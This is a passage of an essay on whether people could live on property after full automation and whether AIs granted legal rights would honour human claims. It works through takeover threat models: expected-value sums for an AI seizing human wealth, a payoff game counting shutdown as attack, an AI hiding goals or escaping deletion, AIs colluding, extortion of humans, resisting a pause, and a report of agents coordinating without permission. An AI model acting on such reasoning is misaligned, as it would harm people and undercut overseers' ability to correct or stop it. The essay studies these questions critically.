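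Davidson's argument is the stronger one if people's AIs are loyal and competent. Even then, people's share could shrink simply because they spend some of their returns. If humans and AIs both earn 20% but humans spend half their returns while AIs reinvest everything, the figures are the same as in the example. A falling share might then just mean that people were enjoying their money, as Barnett would say, but it would still leave them unable to compete for land.

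Kulveit also argued that people who live on investments and taxes depend more heavily on the state to enforce their claims. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Kulveit replied that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He also worried that money can be collected in someone's name without being under their control. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in how the money is spent.

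### People who start with little

Even if people are well off on average, those who own nothing may not be. *Life after work* concedes that they might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve", but considers the risk small for citizens of high-income democracies because their governments will provide for them. Only about a sixth of the world's people live in high-income countries. Trammell and Patel argue that poorer countries have caught up mainly by combining imported machines with cheap labour, and that automation would also put an end to this. Once labour has no value, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it began with.

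Even in the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no stocks. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate. Barnett and his co-founders count family homes among the assets that automation will make valuable, but Trammell and Patel doubt that homes belong on that list. They note that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or AI, and that most of its price comes from the building and from being near other people. The median American house costs about as much as more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so a homeowner may own very little of the land that AIs would want.

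Unequal returns could widen these gaps. In the past, as the rich accumulated capital, wages rose and each extra machine earned less because there were only so many workers to use it. Full automation would end this pattern because machines would no longer need workers. The rich also save more and can buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel therefore expect inequality to grow without limit unless governments tax capital heavily. The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that returns can't stay high forever, because land or something else will run short and rapid progress will soon make each generation of machines obsolete. This might slow the growth of machine owners' wealth, but a land shortage would mostly benefit landowners.

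Barnett claims that the gains would be large and widespread, but not that they would be equal. He thinks people without capital could also rely on charity, their families, or jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare. One critic replied that such jobs would be a "rounding error" next to the number of people who depend on work. For most people with no assets, a decent life would depend on what governments chose to give them.

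### Why states support people who don't work

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury if the economy grew as much as Trammell and Patel imagine. He doesn't mind if other people own galaxies. But he worries that once people have no leverage, any such payment is charity and depends on somebody wanting to make it.

Barnett and colleagues think states will support their citizens because the states will be rich. Social spending has grown with GDP in nearly every country, and much of it goes to the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children, for whom work is hardest and least productive. They add that the wealthy would have abolished progressive taxation long ago if they controlled politics. This is good evidence that people can get support without working. But today's pensioners worked for most of their lives, and they vote alongside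 millions of workers who expect pensions of their own. Nobody knows whether a state would be as generous if almost none of its citizens had ever been needed for work.

Barnett's critics think states became generous because they needed the masses. Myerson (2026) suggests in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the growth of a literate middle class to run large organisations may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse this by letting fewer people direct larger organisations. He also warns that the winners from a new technology may never compensate the losers, even when they gain more than the losers lose. A commenter on LessWrong told Barnett that soldiers mattered more than workers, because rulers had always needed labour but mostly treated labourers badly until firearms made mass armies worth having. Kulveit thought violence was less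 special than the commenter claimed, since a ruler with money can hire mercenaries.

History can't easily settle whether people live well only while they are needed, because wealth, factories, mass armies and voting rights spread through many of the same countries at around the same time. Rentier states offer a little evidence, since they are rich without needing much from their citizens. Qatar treats its citizens well, which supports Barnett. Its migrants do nearly all the work and get few of the benefits, so being needed evidently doesn't guarantee a share, which is awkward for his critics. But Qatari citizens are few, and they can't vote out the ruling family, so their comfort depends on its continued goodwill. No rentier state shows how a government would behave if it could also replace its officials and soldiers with machines.

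The English enclosures are the critics' best example of people losing their livelihood lawfully while the economy grows. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament turned large areas of common land into private property, and many villagers who had lived partly off the commons became landless labourers. The critic who cited the enclosures against Barnett's side said that the elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country. Another commenter replied that enclosure probably made farming more productive, and that England went on to industrialise and raise living standards for every class. He admitted that many people were worse off in the short term, during Engels' pause, the decades when output grew much faster than wages.

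Both are partly right. The enclosures show that secure property rights protect only people whose claims the law recognises, and most villagers had no vote to defend theirs. Landowners needed farm workers throughout, so the enclosures don't show that being needed keeps people safe. The later recovery isn't very reassuring either, because it reached ordinary families largely through wages, which Barnett expects to collapse. People today start from a stronger position than the villagers, with more votes and firmer legal titles. To keep it, those without property would have to hold on to their political power after their labour had lost its value.

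Trammell and Patel think people could keep enough to live well. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They also suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that societies could deliberately keep some power widely distributed, much as people took up exercise when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. They don't explain how to give everyone enough power to be heard without giving someone enough to cause a disaster. A government with a robot army would also have little reason to allow the attempt.

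## Whether powerful AIs would keep to the law

A claim to land, shares or a pension is worth something only while others honour it, and in the future Barnett describes, most of those others are AIs. He expects some of them to be unaligned, but he thinks even those would trade with people rather than rob them, for reasons that don't depend on the AIs caring about people.

Barnett set out much of this case in an outline he posted for comment in 2024 or earlier. He argues that no single AI could take over because many AIs of similar strength will compete. Wealth among individuals, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but one party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. Even identical copies of an AI might not act together, since each might care about its own fate.

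Barnett also thinks that an AI able to win a war would usually prefer not to fight one, because war uses up resources and the loser may lose everything. In his view, human weakness matters less than it seems, because a group that is easy to defeat is also no obstacle. He compares people in such a future to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. A commenter replied that people would remain an indirect threat as long as they could build new AIs with different goals.

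Barnett's main illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has no rights, its owner can rewrite or delete it, so it has good reason to hide its goals or escape. The right to own property and make contracts would let it earn money and buy paperclips openly. An AI of roughly human ability that stole instead would risk being deactivated, and then it would make no more paperclips. Barnett accepts that this reasoning fails for an AI that wants to steal as an end in itself, but he thinks such AIs would be rare.

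In the same outline he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at about 10%. He added that it might be much more likely in the very long run, a problem he would leave to "our smarter descendants". Another commenter asked how he knew that a solution would still exist once AIs were in control. Barnett said he didn't know, but thought smarter agents with more information would be better placed to find one. His answer leaves a serious gap in a case for handing over power permanently, because people living off their property would need AIs to respect their ownership long after those 50 years.

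### What seizure would cost

Suppose an AI lawfully owns 60 units of wealth and humans own 5. If it tries to seize the humans' 5 units, it will have 65 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a probability of success p, its expected wealth after an attempt is 65p, which is more than 60 only if p is above 60/65, or about 92%. Now suppose a successful seizure also makes others less willing to trade and invest, reducing the AI's wealth by 6 units. Even if it succeeded, it would then have 59 units, less than it started with.

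The result depends heavily on what the AI has to lose. If it owned 1 unit and humans owned 90, it would gain from any attempt with more than about a 1% chance of success. An AI that owned nothing would gain from any chance at all, which is the best reason for granting economic rights before AIs become strong. A rich AI might become so secure that it would lose only 1 unit if an attempt failed. If it lost no trust either, it would gain from any attempt with more than a one-in-six chance of success. If an AI were certain to succeed, the loss of trust could deter it only if that loss were at least as large as what people own. Barnett and his critics disagree mainly about whether these losses would stay large as AIs grew more powerful.

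### Trade as a way out of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the same choice as a game between humans and AIs. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They start from present law, under which a company owns its AI and can delete it. The company gains by replacing an AI that only partly shares its goals, and the AI gains by preventing this. An "attack" in their model is any attempt by one side to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts. Each pair of payoffs below lists the humans' payoff first.

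| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein don't think giving AIs a simple right not to be switched off would help much either, because humans would be tempted to withdraw it while they were still stronger.

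Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make many small exchanges that courts can enforce, each with a payoff of 3 for each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Both sides might still attack if each expects the other to, so Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early to show that they mean to cooperate.

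The model makes peace look safer than it is. Salib and Goldstein value future gains as highly as present ones and say that discounting them would only mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 5,000 in total, the same as the model's payoff for attacking. At any higher discount, trading is worth less than attacking. A 0.06% risk of attack before each exchange has much the same effect. Trading more often would make impatience less of a problem, but might not reduce the fear of attack as easily. The model also keeps the payoff for attacking fixed, however rich the other side becomes.

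Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if people have nothing AIs want to buy. They think comparative advantage could keep human labour useful, for instance in maintaining servers, long after AIs are better at everything. But if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy, keeping people alive could cost more than their work was worth. Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence within a century, so he can't rely for long on an argument that depends on the value of human labour.

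### Property as a shared rule

*The case for AI property rights* contains a version of the argument that Barnett could use even if people have only their property to sell. Guive Assadi, who wrote it and is chief of staff at Mechanize, asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars. They could change the constitution, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. In a February 2026 AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he gave the example of Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories.

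Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that AIs could take property only from people who produce nothing. Assadi replied that any AI can expect newer models to make it obsolete, and it would then live on its savings like the people whose property it had helped take. He added that if AIs could stay useful by upgrading themselves, perhaps people could too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade than people because developers can record their training and inspect their workings.

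Russia is a poor test of Assadi's claim, because the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. A closer comparison is the United States driving the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this made other tribes distrust American offers and prolonged expensive wars. But settlers went on buying and selling land among themselves, and the American economy kept growing. A society can rob one group without undermining everyone else's property if the others are confident they won't be next.

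Assadi names three conditions under which AIs might have that confidence. One AI might be so dominant that it needed nobody's trust. AIs might coordinate so well that they could rob people together without fearing one another. Or they might settle on a rule that only AIs can own property. He doubts that coordination will become that good, because even rational parties struggle to prove their strength or bind their future selves. AIs couldn't easily solve this by showing each other their code, since neural networks are hard to interpret. He also thinks "AIs against humans" is just one of many possible divisions, and that denying AIs rights would make it more likely.

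METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that AI agents had coordinated with one another without permission (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). This weakens the assumption that AIs will find it hard to act together. But those agents had no property or legal standing to lose, so the finding doesn't show whether AIs with something to protect would join in robbing people.

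### Rules without a conscience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, debated Barnett in the comments on Barnett's proposal to give AIs legal freedoms. Barnett had argued that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive people. Byrnes compared this to stopping burglars from sneaking around at night by handing them the money. He argued that whatever the legal limits are, a capable AI that doesn't care about people will look for profitable ways to break them.

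He gave the example of an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. For the AI with 60 units, a 60% chance of having 120 gives an expected 72, so the crime is worthwhile even if the AI loses everything when caught. Barnett replied that in the near future a pandemic would damage an economy that AIs depended on, and that the survivors would retaliate. Later, people would be less able to retaliate, but AIs would also have less reason to harm them. Byrnes had already noted that the economic damage matters to AIs only while people still do useful work.

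Their deeper disagreement is about why people obey rules. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone is born with a strong desire for the approval of people they respect, so most of us never seriously consider theft or murder. He argues that honest police officers, judges and soldiers can contain the 1% or so who lack this desire, but that if 99% of powerful agents lacked it, the enforcers would need watching too. Barnett thinks property and contract law spread because they worked, and that people came to value them afterwards. He concludes that rational AIs facing similar problems should adopt similar rules.

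Barnett also argued that societies adapt when people start to benefit from cheating. Many students began using ChatGPT to cheat, and he suggested that schools might respond by requiring supervised work, though he wasn't sure how they would adapt. That is reassuring only if there is an honest supervisor. Otherwise, the example favours Byrnes, because it shows how quickly a norm can weaken among ordinary people once breaking it works.

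Another participant pointed out that companies and states can be ruthless too, yet institutions restrain them fairly well. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that the comparison is imperfect because penalties on a company ultimately work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. The article suggests that courts could instead take an AI's assets or cut off its access to computing power. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to avoid these penalties even if it felt no fear, but only while courts could impose them.

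Barnett's case also draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war when bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting would get each side 40% on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. But if AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy only 1%, they would have no reason to leave people more than 1%.

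Byrnes described such bargains as extortion. He argued that AIs could agree among themselves to take everything people own, then offer people slightly better terms than war. The terms would get worse as people grew weaker, until AIs offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answered that extortion might happen but wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He said he would be content with a comfortable retirement, though he admitted he hadn't fully defended this view. Under Fearon's theory, both sides have a reason to avoid war, but the bargain they reach may not leave the weaker side enough to live on.

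### If power shifts quickly

One commenter on Barnett's outline argued that a sudden shift in power might turn violent. People could use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment, so an unaligned AI that gained an advantage might expect to lose it soon and use it at once. The commenter thought a peaceful deal would be hard to arrange in time. If AIs came to own more than 95% of all capital within a few years but had no political voice, governments might tax it away or confiscate it, but giving AIs a voice might mean abandoning one person, one vote. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and called the other arguments for a sudden takeover significantly weaker. He hoped flexible institutions could adapt before anyone had reason to overthrow them.

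His case therefore depends on takeoff speed, how fast AIs go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. So does Assadi's, because a slow takeoff would give AIs time to acquire property and come to depend on the rules that protect it. Assadi gives a 5% to 10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Assadi thinks r in recent AI research was about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but he expects research to yield smaller gains when AIs can't get more chips or outside data.

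Evidence from later in 2026 makes a slow transition look less likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published the same month, reported that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AIs can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that trend continued, they would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

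These results show that AI is already speeding up its own development. They don't show the kind of explosion Assadi means, because developers have also kept adding chips. They also don't show that one AI will pull far ahead, since rival developers could advance together. METR measured ability, which doesn't predict whether an AI with legal rights would respect the rights of others. But the law would have to change quickly to give AIs a stake in the system before they were strong enough to do without the system.

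### The fight over legal personhood

Economic rights could also help AIs become that strong. Salib and Goldstein describe how this might happen with a moderately powerful AI, one that people can't reliably control but that would still run serious risks by attacking them. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or influence until it could attack without serious risk and no longer gained much from trading with people. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because their model assumes that such an AI would attack anyway if it had none. If people could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, granting them would have needlessly made it more dangerous.

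Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. AIs might have to keep records of how they used computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Barnett also thinks some controls should accompany rights.

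Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that such limits wouldn't last. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Their November paper distinguishes natural personhood, which the law recognises in human beings, from juristic personhood, which it grants to companies for convenience. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified, lasting consciousness capable of feelings such as joy and pain, and that current AIs probably lack one. They oppose juristic personhood for AIs because they expect that AIs with almost any rights would use them to gain more, until people lost all power.

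In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel objects that rights are for "freedom from control". If AIs could vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. They might not need new rights to gain influence, because companies can already spend money to influence elections, and an AI running a company could do the same. Barnett's proposal doesn't require giving AIs the vote, but economic rights could bring them political power in this way. Hoel and Aguirre recommend keeping AIs under human control, registering them and making their decisions readable in court.

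Lawmakers are already taking sides. Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four American states prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI. AI Frontiers counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills of the first kind since 2022, and calls them premature. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, as Brakel (2026) notes in *Should AIs be people too?*

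In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that rights would not prevent people from stopping a dangerous AI. They published in October, before Hoel and Aguirre, answering similar worries from Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others. If an AI had only the rights of a company, the state could dissolve the company. An AI recognised as a natural person would probably have a right to go on existing, but they argue that American law would still allow a mandatory off-switch. Switching an AI off while saving its weights and current state is reversible, so it is more like quarantine or detention before trial than execution. They also suggest that an AI with rights might cooperate with a suspension that an AI facing deletion would resist.

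This is a good answer to the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but a weaker one to Hoel and Aguirre, who fear that AIs would gain the power to change or ignore the law. Dissolving a company wouldn't stop an AI that could move its money and copies of itself abroad. An AI might also resist even a reversible pause if the delay could ruin its plans.

Salib and Goldstein point out that even if the switch were unreliable, an AI would still risk a lot by attacking. In the invented example, a switch that worked one time in ten would limit the AI's chance of success to at most 90%, below the 92% it needs. But somebody would have to enforce the court order and cut the power, and in the future Barnett expects, AIs would do most of that work.
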